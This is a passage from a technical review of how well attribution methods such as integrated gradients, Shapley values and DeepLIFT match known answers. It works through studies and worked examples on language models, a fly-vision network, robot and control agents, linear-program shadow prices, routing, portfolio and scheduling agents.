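Two studies from October 2026 address that question directly for integrated gradients by comparing its scores with the effects of switching off parts of a model. Neither study uses a trained agent of the kind discussed so far, and both score the model's internal parts rather than its inputs.

#### A suggestion in the prompt

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, studied two language models that write out their reasoning before answering. The models judged whether a story's author had behaved badly, with or without a suggestion in the prompt that the author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%. Only 113 of its 500 responses mentioned the suggestion, so reading the reasoning was not enough to see how the suggestion worked.

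A language model writes one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Im and colleagues kept a finished response fixed and compared the model's predictions for each next token with and without the suggestion. They trained a small network to add an *edit*, a list of numbers, to the model's internal values at every token, so that its predictions under one prompt became more like those under the other. Integrated gradients divided the improvement among the edits, with no edits as the baseline. To measure the real effect of an edit, they removed it, kept the others and ran the rest of the model again.

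For each text they tested ten edits, the five with the largest scores and five chosen at random. These are the median rank correlations with the measured effects:

| Model | Integrated gradients | Size of the edit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 0.53 |

The last column is a useful control because a large edit probably has a large effect wherever it is. Integrated gradients does better, but the comparison favors it somewhat because half of the edits were chosen for their extreme scores, and a wide spread of scores tends to raise a correlation.

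The match also concerns the added edits more than the original model. For DeepSeek, the edits reproduced only 47.8% of the difference that the suggestion made. The researchers therefore used the scores to form a hypothesis about which tokens carry the suggestion's influence, and tested it on the unedited model. The highest scores had often fallen on the words of the question and on spaces, line breaks and punctuation. The researchers replaced the model's internal values at such tokens with those from the other prompt and found that these tokens carry a substantial part of the influence. This second intervention is more convincing because it does not rely on the trained edits.

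#### 604 connections in a model of the fly's eye

*Flyvis* is a neural network whose wiring follows the visual system of the fruit fly. It watches short movies and estimates the direction in which things are moving. Its neurons belong to 64 cell types, with 604 kinds of connection between them. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, switched off every kind of connection in turn, in ten trained versions of the network, and measured the effect on its estimate of motion:

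$$e_j = \frac{M - M_{\setminus j}}{M}$$

Here *M* is the intact network's estimate and $M_{\setminus j}$ is its estimate without connection *j*. He tested all 604 connections, so the known answer is complete.

But there are several ways to turn a connection off. He replaced its signal with zero, with its average over other movies, or with its signal during a different movie. These replacements test different things. If a connection always carries a signal of 10, replacing that signal with zero may have a large effect, but replacing it with its average, which is also 10, has none.

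The same choice affects integrated gradients scores through the baseline. Dhawan compared these scores with the measured effects for two movies, one of a moving pattern and one of a flickering pattern that the network responds to as if it were moving backward. The last column shows how many of the 20 most influential connections were also among the 20 with the highest scores.

| Baseline | Replacement in the test | Rank correlation, moving pattern | Rank correlation, flickering pattern | Top-20 overlap |
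|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.777 | 0.614 | 47% |
| Zero | Average | 0.122 | 0.007 | 44% |
| Average | Average | 0.565 | 0.385 | 51% |
| Zero | Other movie | 0.218 | −0.061 | 45% |
| Other movie | Other movie | 0.638 | 0.118 | 49% |

When the baseline differs from the replacement, the rank correlation falls from 0.777 to 0.122 for the moving pattern and almost to zero for the flickering one. A researcher who saw only the second row would conclude that integrated gradients had failed, although the scores and the test compared the input with different values. Masking tests have the same weakness, but the effects measured here come from every connection.

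The top-20 overlap hardly changes, and at 44% to 51% it is far above the 3% expected from a random ranking. So even with the wrong baseline, the scores can identify many of the important connections, but not the order or size of the effects across the whole network.

Matching the two does not make the correlation perfect, and a simpler method, *edge attribution patching*, did better. It multiplies the gradient at the intact network by the change the replacement makes. With the average as the replacement, its correlations were 0.884 and 0.860, compared with 0.565 and 0.385 for integrated gradients. One likely reason is that integrated gradients changes all 604 connections together along its path, while the test changes one and leaves the others intact.

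A small formula shows how this can change a ranking. Let the output be x₁x₂ + 0.8x₃, with all three inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros. Removing one input at a time lowers the output by 1, 1 and 0.8, and the gradient times the change gives the same numbers. Integrated gradients splits the product between its two factors and gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, so the third input ranks first instead of last. In the truck example, the gradient failed instead, giving scores of zero to two shops whose removal effects were 4 and 2. Which method comes closer to the removal effects depends on the model.

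Removing connections one at a time does not show how they work together. Dhawan also tested how many connections the network needs to get at least six of eight movies right, by keeping the highest-ranked ones and setting the rest to zero. The median was 320 of the 604 whether he ranked them by integrated gradients or by the measured effect of removing each one, so more accurate scores would not have lowered that number.

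### Behavior, outcomes and predictions

These experiments measured what a network puts out at one moment. An agent's decision also has consequences, and Beechey and colleagues define separate Shapley values for them. The values differ only in the quantity that the features share among themselves. If the agent is in state *s* and can see only the features in a set *C*, the three quantities are:

$$v_{\text{behavior}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C\big]$$

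$$v_{\text{outcome}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[G_t \mid S_t = s\big]$$

$$v_{\text{prediction}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat v(S) \mid S_C = s_C\big]$$

*Behavior* is the probability π of taking action *a*, averaged over the states the agent visits that have the same visible feature values. *Prediction* is an estimate $\hat v$ of the return, averaged over the same states. *Outcome* is the return the agent actually collects under a modified policy μ, which bases its action on the visible features in state *s* and follows the original policy everywhere else.

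The driverless car example from earlier is small enough to solve exactly. Each sign now shows the distance to the goal as well as an arrow. The first junction's sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the second's points left and shows 2 miles. As before, the return is 8 from the first junction whichever way the car turns, and 9 from the second if it turns correctly.

If the car sees neither arrow nor distance at the first junction, it has to act on the average of the two junctions, so it turns right with probability 0.5. Either feature alone reveals which junction it is at, and the car then turns right for certain. The two features therefore share the gain of 0.5 equally. Working out the rest in the same way gives:

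| Junction | Feature | Behavior | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Arrow | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| First | Distance | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second | Arrow | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Second | Distance | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the arrow changes the car's action but not how much reward it gets. The predictions there are negative because 8 is below the average of 8.5.

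The distance scores as high as the arrow even if the car's program uses only the arrow, because these values are computed by filling in hidden features with what is likely given the visible ones. Integrated gradients would correctly give the distance zero, so a disagreement between the two methods is not evidence against integrated gradients. Beechey and colleagues prefer to hide features this way because ignoring the visible ones can mean running the policy on impossible states, such as a left arrow at 10 miles.

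The signs of the scores can differ too, as in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind where the code has two letters, each A or B. The agent has three guesses and loses a point for each wrong one. It first guesses AA and learns that exactly one letter is right, which leaves AB and BA. This clue scores positive for behavior and outcome because it tells the agent what to try next. It scores negative for prediction because the agent now expects to lose another half point, whereas learning that no letter was right would have left only BB and no further loss. Someone who mistook the prediction score for the clue's value would conclude that the clue was harmful.

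#### Approximating the values

Exact values quickly become impractical to compute as features are added. An even smaller version of Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, still requires 2⁸ × 53 = 13,568 returns for its outcome values alone, one for each set of visible features in each state. Each extra feature doubles the number of sets.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* replaces the calculation with trained networks. One network takes the state being explained and the set of visible features as additional inputs, so it can estimate all the returns without learning each one separately. Another network then estimates the Shapley values. In the version with 53 states, the mean squared errors fell below 0.01. A mean squared error of 0.01 would correspond to an error of about 0.1 per score, which is still large compared with shares like the car's 0.25.

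The method also ran on versions with up to 36 features and more than 10¹¹ states, where nobody can compute the exact answer. Training stabilized after about the same number of steps in all of them, but this does not prove that the values are accurate. The network that estimates the Shapley values learns from another network's approximations and reproduces their errors. For explanations of behavior, the paper also tests replacing that intermediate network with randomly sampled states. In the small game, this halved the training time and matched the accuracy of training on exact quantities. The estimates for large games, however, cannot yet serve as known answers for testing integrated gradients.

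### Hiding a sensor for a whole episode

A simpler way to measure what the return depends on is to hide one input while the agent keeps running. Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues did this in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, with agents for six simulated control tasks, one with a moon lander and five with robots that learn to move fast. They used KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by replacing inputs with samples from the data and needs no gradients, so the results do not directly concern integrated gradients. But they do test whether scores for an action support conclusions about performance, an inference that users of either method often make.

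Each robot has several motors, so each input has one score per motor. The importance of input *j* averages the absolute scores over *N* moments and *A* motors:

$$\text{FI}_j = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{i=1}^{A} \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big|\phi_{j,i}^{(n)}\big|$$

Dividing by $\sigma_i$, the standard deviation of motor *i*'s commands, keeps the motors with the largest range from dominating. The researchers then fixed one input at its average value for 100 whole episodes and recorded the mean return. If inputs that are important for the action are also important for performance, fixing them should give low returns, and the correlation between importance and return should be strongly negative.

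| Task | Inputs | Correlation between importance and return |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.91 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | −0.83 |
| Walker2d | 17 | −0.69 |
| Ant | 27 | −0.56 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | −0.53 |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.04 |

Hopper, a robot with a single leg, is the clear exception. Hiding any of its 11 inputs drastically reduced the return, whatever the input's importance score. Some inputs with low scores were also vital in the other tasks. Videos of these cases showed robots falling over or entering a state in which the simulator ends the episode.

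Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that such failures are more likely in unstable tasks, where a fall is irreversible, and that interactions between inputs may contribute. Averaging over time could also cause them. Suppose one input shifts a motor's command by 0.1 at every step, and another shifts it by 1 only in the one step in a hundred when the robot is about to tip over. Their average importances are 0.1 and 0.01, but without the second input the robot falls. Both scores describe the commands correctly, but they can't show which commands keep the robot upright.

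An average return can be just as misleading. Swimmer is a chain of segments that moves by swinging its front tip from side to side. Without the tip's angle, its agent cannot tell which side the tip is on. In some episodes it swims well and in others it stops completely, so the mean return describes neither kind.

Hiding inputs one at a time also misses redundancy. Hiding several inputs together often caused a complete breakdown, even when hiding each one alone did little harm. Similarly, the fly model needed half of its connections in place to work. So a small drop in return after hiding one input doesn't mean the agent could do without that input in every situation.

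### Retraining with the top-ranked sensors

Engineers who build a robot want to know which sensors it needs. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, used integrated gradients to answer this for a simulated four-legged robot. Their policies read 64 numbers from nine types of sensor reading, including joint positions, joint torques and foot contacts. The researchers proceeded as follows:

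1. They trained policies for three skills: getting up after a fall, trotting and bounding.
2. At every moment of a movement, they computed how much each of the 64 numbers contributed to the robot's actions.
3. They added up the contributions over the whole movement and expressed each type's total as a percentage.
4. They trained new policies that read only the highest-ranked types.

Joint positions, the direction of gravity relative to the body, and the body's linear and angular velocity together accounted for about 80% of the total in all three skills. The same four types ranked highest for trotting and bounding on rough ground and at stepping rates from 1 to 5 per second.

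Policies trained on these four types performed about as well as those trained on all nine. When key types were missing, performance or the rate of successful training dropped significantly. The four types were also enough to learn pacing and galloping, which the ranking had not used. These results are good evidence that the ranking found a useful set of sensors, since they would have been unlikely if the scores had been noise.

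But, as with the remove-and-retrain test, success shows only that the remaining inputs are enough to learn the task, not what the old policy used. For example, if the foot sensors measure where the feet are relative to the body, a new policy can work this out from the joint positions. Retraining without the foot sensors would then succeed even if the old policy relied heavily on them and integrated gradients had wrongly scored them near zero.

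The Hopper experiment shows that an agent can depend on inputs its task doesn't require. The trained agent earned about 3,660 with all 11 inputs, and hiding any one of them was disastrous. Engelhardt and colleagues then trained new agents, each without one of the inputs from the start, and most of them earned around 3,000 or more. The exceptions were the agents without the torso angle, the thigh angle or the foot's rotation speed. The task therefore strictly requires few of the inputs, if any.

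Other sets of sensors may also work, since there are 126 ways to choose four types out of nine. Yu and colleagues describe earlier work in which a robot ran fast over natural terrain using joint positions, joint velocities, the direction of gravity and its own previous actions. That list does not include the body's linear velocity, one of their four key types. Retraining on randomly chosen sets of four would show how much of the success is due to the ranking.

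Retraining cannot check some of the most interesting scores. The direction of gravity ranked highest while the robot was turning itself over after a fall, and joint positions ranked highest once it was standing. A policy trained without a sensor lacks it during the whole movement, so it cannot show when the sensor matters. One could test this by briefly freezing the gravity reading that the trained policy receives, without retraining it, once during the turn and once while the robot stands. If the scores are right, the robot's commands should change more during the turn.

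## Decisions under constraints

Many decision models allocate scarce resources, such as vehicles, machine time or money. An optimization solver can find the best decision for these problems and calculate how much each limit worsens the best achievable result. This gives a known answer without any experiment on the agent. However, that answer describes the task, and a network may respond to the limits differently.

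### Binding constraints and shadow prices

Suppose every delivery needs one truck and one driver. A company with 8 trucks and 6 drivers can make min(8, 6) = 6 deliveries. The number of drivers is a *binding* constraint, because the best plan uses all of them. Two trucks go unused, so the number of trucks is not binding. The shadow price of a resource is how much one extra unit would improve the best result. Here it is 1 delivery for a driver and 0 for a truck.

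This is a small *linear program*, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. With $x_1$ trucks, $x_2$ drivers and *y* deliveries, the company maximizes *y* subject to $y \le x_1$ and $y \le x_2$. The shadow prices come from a second linear program, the *dual*:

$$\min_{\lambda_1, \lambda_2 \ge 0}\ \lambda_1 x_1 + \lambda_2 x_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 = 1$$

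Putting all the weight on the scarcer resource minimizes the dual objective, so λ = (0, 1). The dual's value is then 0 × 8 + 1 × 6 = 6, which equals the number of deliveries. A linear program with a finite optimum always has the same optimal value as its dual.

Shadow prices hold only over a range. Two more drivers would raise the number of deliveries to 8, but a third would add nothing because the trucks would then run out.

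### One decision, several known answers

Suppose a network has learned this rule exactly and computes it as $x_1 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The baseline is (0, 0), meaning no trucks and no drivers.

*Integrated gradients.* At a fraction α of the way along the line, there are 8α trucks and 6α drivers. Drivers are scarcer at every point, so the gradient is always (0, 1) and the scores are (8 × 0, 6 × 1) = (0, 6).

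Under DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, the ReLU's multiplier is 1 because its input and output both rise from 0 to 2. The trucks contribute 8 directly and −8 through the ReLU. The drivers contribute 6 because their two minus signs cancel. The scores for trucks and drivers are again (0, 6).

DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule treats the ReLU's upward change of 8 and downward change of −6 separately. The upward change adds 8 to the ReLU's output if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, an average of 5. The downward change adds 0 if it comes first and −6 if it comes second, an average of −3. The trucks therefore score 8 − 5 = 3, and the drivers score 3.

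The Shapley values are (3, 3). The resource added first contributes nothing, the one added second contributes 6, and each resource is second in half of the orders.

*Removal effects.* Without trucks there are no deliveries, and without drivers there are none either. The effects are (6, 6), twice the output.

| Method or answer | Trucks | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow price | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 6 |
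| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 0 | 6 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 3 |
| Removal effect | 6 | 6 |

Shadow prices, Shapley values and removal effects are all exact, but they give different values. A manager deciding whom to hire next needs the shadow prices. A manager estimating what a strike would cost needs the removal effects, and a truck owner and a drivers' agency splitting the revenue might prefer the Shapley values. If a benchmark used shadow prices as the known answer, integrated gradients would pass and RevealCancel would fail. Using Shapley values would reverse these results, although neither method has made a mistake.

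The match between integrated gradients and shadow prices is not a coincidence. Let *V*(*b*) be the best result when the limits are *b*, and suppose the limits are the only constants in the constraints. Halving every limit then halves the best plan, so *V*(α*b*) = α*V*(*b*) and the shadow prices stay the same along the whole line from zero. Integrated gradients therefore gives each limit

$$\text{IG}_i = b_i \lambda_i$$

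wherever the shadow prices are unique. Completeness is then the equality between the program and its dual. Sundararajan and colleagues note that economists already had this method, as Aumann–Shapley cost sharing, which dates from 1974.

With another baseline, the attributions can stop matching the shadow prices. If the company had 2 trucks and 6 drivers yesterday, it made 2 deliveries. Today's 4 extra deliveries are all attributed to the trucks, because the number of drivers has not changed. The trucks' shadow price today is still zero, because the company now has more trucks than it can use.

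Ties are also a problem. With 6 trucks and 6 drivers, adding one truck or one driver alone allows no more deliveries, but losing either means one fewer delivery. Any two nonnegative prices that add up to 1 then solve the dual. The line from the baseline runs along the kink, where the gradient is undefined, so integrated gradients is undefined. Software usually sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, which gives (6, 0) for the network above but (0, 6) for the equivalent $x_2 - \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$.

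### The decision and its value

In the delivery example, the decision and the objective were the same number, but usually they differ. Suppose a bakery has 10 oven hours and 4 kilos of butter. A batch of cakes takes an hour and a kilo of butter and earns 3, while a batch of bread takes an hour and earns 2. The best plan is 4 batches of cakes and 6 of bread, which earn 24.

An hour has a shadow price of 2 because it allows another batch of bread, and a kilo of butter has a shadow price of 1 because it turns a batch of bread into cakes. But the number of cake batches is min(butter, hours) = 4, which an extra hour would not change. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients therefore correctly attributes 4 of these batches to butter and 0 to hours, although hours have the higher shadow price. Attribution scores can be compared with shadow prices only if they explain the earnings rather than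 the production plan.

Steinmann, Zečević and colleagues (2022), in *Machines Explaining Linear Programs*, applied attribution methods to linear programs. They obtained useful explanations for several problems, but found that the properties these methods have on neural networks do not necessarily hold for linear programs. In the bakery example, completeness fails when the earnings from bread rise from 2 to 4. The best plan jumps from 4 batches of cakes to none, but the number of batches is constant on either side of the jump, so its gradient is zero and integrated gradients attributes none of the change to the earnings. At exactly 3, every plan that fills the oven earns 30, and the solver returns only one of them. Steinmann and colleagues found that such ties can also cause problems.

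In *Attributions Beyond Neural Networks*, Busch, Zečević and colleagues (2022) first turned linear programs into functions that capture, for example, whether a plan is feasible or what each input costs. They could distinguish the results of the plain gradient from those of LIME only by the size of the perturbations. Both methods are *directed*, meaning that a score describes what happens when the input increases. They also tested shuffling an input's values, which is undirected. A shadow price is directed, so an undirected score can at best match its size. Busch and colleagues also faced the problem of choosing a baseline for integrated gradients.

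### Weighting scores by shadow prices

Afifi (2026), in *Constraint-Anchored Attribution*, uses shadow prices to correct attribution scores. The study covers neural networks that build a plan one step at a time, for three problems:

| Problem | Task | Groups of constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle routing | Serve 50 customers within their time windows without overloading a vehicle | Capacity, time windows, spatial |
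| Orienteering | Choose among 20 customers to collect the most prizes within a travel budget | Prize, budget, spatial |
| Job-shop scheduling | Order the operations of 10 jobs and assign them to 5 machines | Order within a job, machine eligibility |

Each group has its own inputs, such as the customers' demands for capacity. The score of group *k* for choosing action *a* in state *s* is

$$\Lambda_k = \lambda_k \sum_{j \in k} \left|\frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial x_j}\, x_j\right|$$

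The sum is gradient times input, added up over the group. The weight λₖ is the average absolute shadow price of the group's constraints.

For example, suppose the sums for capacity, time windows and spatial constraints are 3, 5 and 4, and the weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The unweighted method ranks time windows first. The weighted scores are 0.3, 1.0 and 3.6, so spatial constraints come first. Afifi argues that time windows tend to get large sums because they supply two numbers per customer, even when they are not what limits the plan. (A location normally has two coordinates as well.)

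The shadow prices come from a relaxed problem that allows fractional decisions, such as sending half a vehicle to a customer, so its solution can differ from the real plan. Suppose a van carries 50 kilos, and three parcels weighing 10, 20 and 30 kilos earn 60, 100 and 120. The relaxed solution takes the first two parcels and two-thirds of the third, so an extra kilo of capacity is worth 4. The best plan with whole parcels takes the second and third, and an extra kilo would add nothing.

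The weights also depend only on the problem, so two different networks get the same weights. The combined score therefore mixes what the network responds to with what the relaxed task requires. These can differ, since Afifi's networks produced plans about 7% to 11% worse than those of classical optimization methods.

#### Certified counterfactuals

To obtain a reference answer, Afifi looks for a small change to the problem that makes the network choose a different action:

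1. Add random noise to one group of inputs, taking the groups in turn.
2. Reject the altered problem if it contains an impossible value, such as a negative demand.
3. Check whether the network's preferred action changes.
4. After 128 attempts, keep the successful change with the smallest total absolute size, and ask a constraint solver to confirm that the altered problem is valid.

The group altered in the final change is the reference answer. These are the shares of decisions on which each method's top group matched it:

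| Problem | Certified decisions | Gradient times input | Weighted by shadow prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle routing | 344 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Orienteering | 281 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Job-shop scheduling | 59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The comparison method is gradient times input. Afifi says integrated gradients and DeepLIFT have the same weakness but tests neither. They could do better or worse than 0.75 and 0.35, because gradient times input gives zero to saturated inputs, as in the truck example.

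In orienteering, weighting corrected 178 wrong answers but made 60 right ones wrong. Another variant, which estimates the shadow prices differently, scored 0.00 on all three problems.

How the shadow prices are combined matters just as much. In orienteering, averaging them within each group never gave the same top group as summing them, because there are far more spatial constraints than prize constraints. Averaging matched the reference on 217 of the 281 decisions, so if both methods were compared on the same decisions, summing could have matched at most 64, or 0.23 of them. Afifi chose averaging partly because it recovers the reference answer for orienteering, so that result is not an independent test of the method.

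#### What the reference measures

Each group has its own noise scale, which Afifi does not list, and the scale alone can determine which group wins. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 for the 100 coordinates of 50 customers and 0.2 for their 50 demands. The total absolute change is then about 4 for the coordinates and 8 for the demands, with little variation between draws. The coordinates therefore win as soon as one of their draws changes the action. A total change of 1 in the demands might have changed the action too, but the sampler almost never draws one that small.

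Afifi reports that each problem had the same winning group throughout the 54 configurations tested: spatial for vehicle routing, prize for orienteering and eligibility for job-shop scheduling. The configurations cover three training runs, three ways to measure the size of a change, two treatments of group size and the three problems, but they do not vary the noise scales. In the example with coordinates and demands, the coordinates would also win by the root of the summed squares (0.5 against 1.4), by the largest single change (about 0.14 against 0.50) and by the average change per number (0.04 against 0.16).

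Some of this stability may be automatic. Each attempt changes one group and leaves the others at zero, so once the winning change is fixed, every measure of size assigns it to the same group. A different measure could change the answer only if it were also used to choose the winner.

If one group is nearly always the correct answer, a method can score well by choosing it every time. In job-shop scheduling, both methods chose eligibility for all 59 decisions and scored 1.00, as a constant guess would have. Those 59 are only 15% of the 384 decisions examined, because the search found no successful change for the rest. For the other two problems, Afifi does not report how often each group was correct. If the spatial group was always correct in vehicle routing, a constant guess would score higher than the weighted method's 0.97.

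A stronger test would search for the smallest effective change in each group separately, relative to how much that group normally varies. It would also report the score from always giving the same answer.

#### Why most unconstrained changes were impossible

Afifi also ran the sampler without any feasibility check, adding noise to all groups at once. Only 19.3% of the altered routing problems passed the check afterward. In the rest, a customer had a negative demand or a time window that closed before it opened.

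A single bad value makes the whole problem invalid. If each of the 50 customers independently has a 3.2% chance of getting a bad value, only 0.968⁵⁰ ≈ 20% of the problems remain valid. The share of invalid problems therefore depends on the noise scale and the number of customers, and changing one group at a time or adding less noise would lower it. Afifi cites the figure against RouteExplainer, an earlier method for explaining routes, but it comes from Afifi's own sampler.

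Checking feasibility is worthwhile because we can learn little about a network's ordinary decisions from how it reacts to a negative demand. Most of the benefit came from simple checks on values. The constraint solver then accepted every remaining change in vehicle routing and job-shop scheduling, and rejected 34 of 315 in orienteering. Even a valid problem can be unlike anything in the training data.

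#### How many customers a decision needs

Another of Afifi's tests could compare attribution methods without the reference groups. It ranks the customers by attribution, keeps the top *k* in the network's input, and replaces the rest with a baseline value. It looks for the smallest *k*, up to 25, that preserves the decision in at least 80% of 70 noisy copies of the problem. In vehicle routing, it found such a *k* for 40 of 64 decisions, with a mean of 5 customers and a median of 2. Most of the failures were near-ties between two actions. Nobody appears to have run this test with integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, which would show whether either method needs fewer customers to preserve the decision. The result would depend on the baseline value, as in other masking tests.

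### A portfolio judged in hindsight

Portfolios have constraints too, because their weights must add up to 100% and, in many funds, can't be negative. In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management*, Guan and Liu (2021) trained two agents, one with the A2C algorithm and one with PPO, to divide money among the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones index every day. The agents' inputs were four technical indicators for each stock and the covariances between the stocks' returns. They trained the agents on data from 2009 to June 2020 and tested them on the following 14 months.

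Guan and Liu use a solver given each day's actual returns to find the best portfolio in hindsight. They fit a linear regression that predicts each stock's contribution from its four indicators, and use the coefficients to calculate four reference importances per day. For the agents, they apply integrated gradients to the estimated value and add up each indicator's scores over the 30 stocks. They correlate the two sets of four numbers for each day and average the correlations. To test longer-term prediction, they also compare the agents' scores with the reference importances averaged over 20 days.

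| Agent | Mean correlation, one day | Mean correlation, 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.024 | 0.09 |
| A2C | 0.030 | 0.078 |

All four values are close to zero. The one-day results do not differ significantly from zero, but in Guan and Liu's test the 20-day results do, at the 5% level for PPO and the 10% level for A2C. With only four indicators, the correlation between two unrelated sets has a standard deviation of about 0.58, so a single day's correlation is almost no evidence of a relationship. Neighboring 20-day averages share 19 days, so a test that treats them as independent exaggerates the significance.

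Low correlations could mean that integrated gradients misdescribes the agents, or equally that the agents rely on different indicators from the hindsight portfolio, which is likely because they cannot see the future. Suppose the reference importances are 4, 3, 2 and 1. A correlation of −1 could come from accurate scores for an agent that uses the indicators in the reverse order, or from reversed scores for an agent that matches the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because, in every test they could think of, it was difficult to separate the model's errors from the attribution method's.

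For these scores, the formula partly resolves the question. The baseline sets one indicator to zero for all stocks and leaves everything else unchanged. By completeness, the indicator's total score is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{30} \text{IG}_i = Q(s, w) - Q(s_{\text{without the indicator}},\, w)$$

where *Q* is the estimated value of holding portfolio *w* in state *s*. This is the removal effect of the whole indicator. Anyone with the network could check the scores by evaluating it twice, without the hindsight portfolio. The study therefore does not test how integrated gradients divides credit between indicators that interact, and the target is the value the agent expects, not the portfolio it chooses.

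The zero baseline is also inconsistent across the indicators. Zero is neutral for two of them, but the relative strength index runs from 0 to 100 and is neutral at 50. A value of zero on that index means that prices only fell.

The reference also has a weakness. Guan and Liu set the penalty on risk to 0.5 times the variance for their other portfolios. If the hindsight portfolio uses the same penalty, almost all its money goes into the day's best stock, and the regression mostly describes that stock's indicators. For example, suppose one stock gains 3%, another gains 2%, and each has a daily variance of 0.0004. The risk penalty for holding only the first is 0.0002, far less than the 0.005 lost by splitting the money equally.

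Guan and Liu compare the agents with four conventional prediction methods, whose mean correlations were 0.034 to 0.068 for one day and −0.03 to −0.006 for 20 days. They conclude that the agents' better long-term prediction explains their better returns. But the importances for those methods come from a regression on the same day's actual returns, much like the reference, so part of the difference may be due to how the importances were measured.

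### Scheduling and stated hypotheses

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI*, Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues (2024) had no solver's answer to compare against and wrote down in advance what a sensible agent should do. Their agent schedules a production line at a German maker of household appliances. One station makes eight types of product in lots of 50, a buffer stores them, and four other stations finish them. To decide which type to make next, the agent uses 33 inputs, including demand, how long the stock of each product will last, and the last product made.

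Its reward penalizes switching between products and a quantity called *criticality*:

$$\text{criticality} = \frac{\text{demand over the next 24 hours}}{\text{time the buffered stock will last}}$$

This suggested that the agent should favor a product with high demand or a low buffer, and that it should prefer to continue with the last product to avoid a switch. Fischer and colleagues compared these two hypotheses with the DeepSHAP and gradient times input scores for 103 decisions.

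These are the seven largest scores from gradient times input for choosing product 5, with the signs that the hypotheses imply:

| Input | Score | Expected sign |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer of product 5 | −0.17 | − |
| Buffer of product 8 | 0.12 | + |
| Last product was 5 | 0.10 | + |
| Remaining demand for product 5 | 0.08 | + |
| Buffer of product 1 | 0.07 | + |
| Buffer of product 6 | −0.06 | + |
| 24-hour demand for product 8 | −0.05 | − |

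Six of the seven scores have the expected sign. Fischer and colleagues also count product 6 as support, although its score has the wrong sign. Overall, DeepSHAP matched the hypotheses more often, including in a second week of data. Gradient times input gave very small scores for rarely made products and did not clearly support both hypotheses for them.

Part of DeepSHAP's advantage probably comes from its baseline. The input "last product was 7" is 0 for nearly every decision, and gradient times input scores it zero in those cases. DeepSHAP compares the input with an average slightly above zero, so its score can reflect that *not* having just made product 7 counts against making it now. If the gradient scores are averages over all 103 decisions, rare products get small scores because their inputs are usually 0. For example, an input that contributes 0.5 when active, but is active in only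 3 decisions, averages 0.015.

The hypotheses are also hard to refute. A full buffer that counts against making a product supports the criticality hypothesis, but if it counts in favor, the agent may be avoiding a switch. When higher remaining demand for product 1 favored making product 8, Fischer and colleagues explained the result by saying that the 24-hour demand matters more. A hypothesis that allows either sign cannot be used to determine which attribution method is right.

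Even a clear match would show only that the scores agree with what the reward encourages, which may differ from what the agent learned. Fischer and colleagues also had to rebuild the network for the attribution software, and the copy chose a different product from the original in 5 cases. They did not measure how faithfully the scores describe either network. A direct test would be to lower one product's buffer reading in the original agent, leave the other inputs unchanged, and record whether the probability of making that product rises.

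### Policies with a known form

A better test would use a policy whose optimal form is known and whose response to each input can be calculated directly. Inventory control offers several candidates, such as DeepStock, Alibaba's restocking system, which subtracts total inventory, both on the shelf and in transit, from a learned target. If the target does not itself depend on stock, each extra unit in either place must lower a positive order by one. With a target of 100, 30 units on the shelf and 20 in transit, the order is 50. Against a baseline with the same target and no stock, the correct scores are −30 for stock on the shelf and −20 for stock in transit.

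*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that building in this rule also made training easier. One training algorithm needed 7 configurations instead of 32 to outperform a competing approach, and another needed 11 instead of 17. But the rule fixes only how stock enters the order. How the network arrives at the target remains unknown, so the test does not cover the scores for promotions or past sales.

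*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Neural Additive Models for Inventory Management* (2023) uses a network that learns a separate function for each input and adds the results. A manager can plot each function to see how that input affects the order. As in any additive model, an input's integrated gradients score equals the change in its function from the baseline, so any other result would be a software or numerical integration error. The model is therefore useful for checking implementations, but it can't test how a method divides credit for interactions between inputs, because it has no interactions.

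*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Networks* (2023) includes problems whose hidden structure lets researchers calculate or bound the lowest possible cost. As with the Connect Four agents, good performance alone does not show which inputs a neural network uses. To test attribution methods on these problems, researchers would also have to change each input and compare the network's orders with the best possible orders.

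Linear control also gives exact answers. When a system's dynamics are linear and its costs are quadratic, the best action is a weighted sum of the state's entries. With weights of −2 and −1, the best action for a state of (3, 1) is −7, and against a baseline of zeros every complete method discussed here attributes −6 to the first entry and −1 to the second. If the motor cannot go below −5, the action stops at −5 and the methods disagree, as they did for the capped order. Integrated gradients then gives (−4.29, −0.71), while the Shapley values are (−4.5, −0.5).

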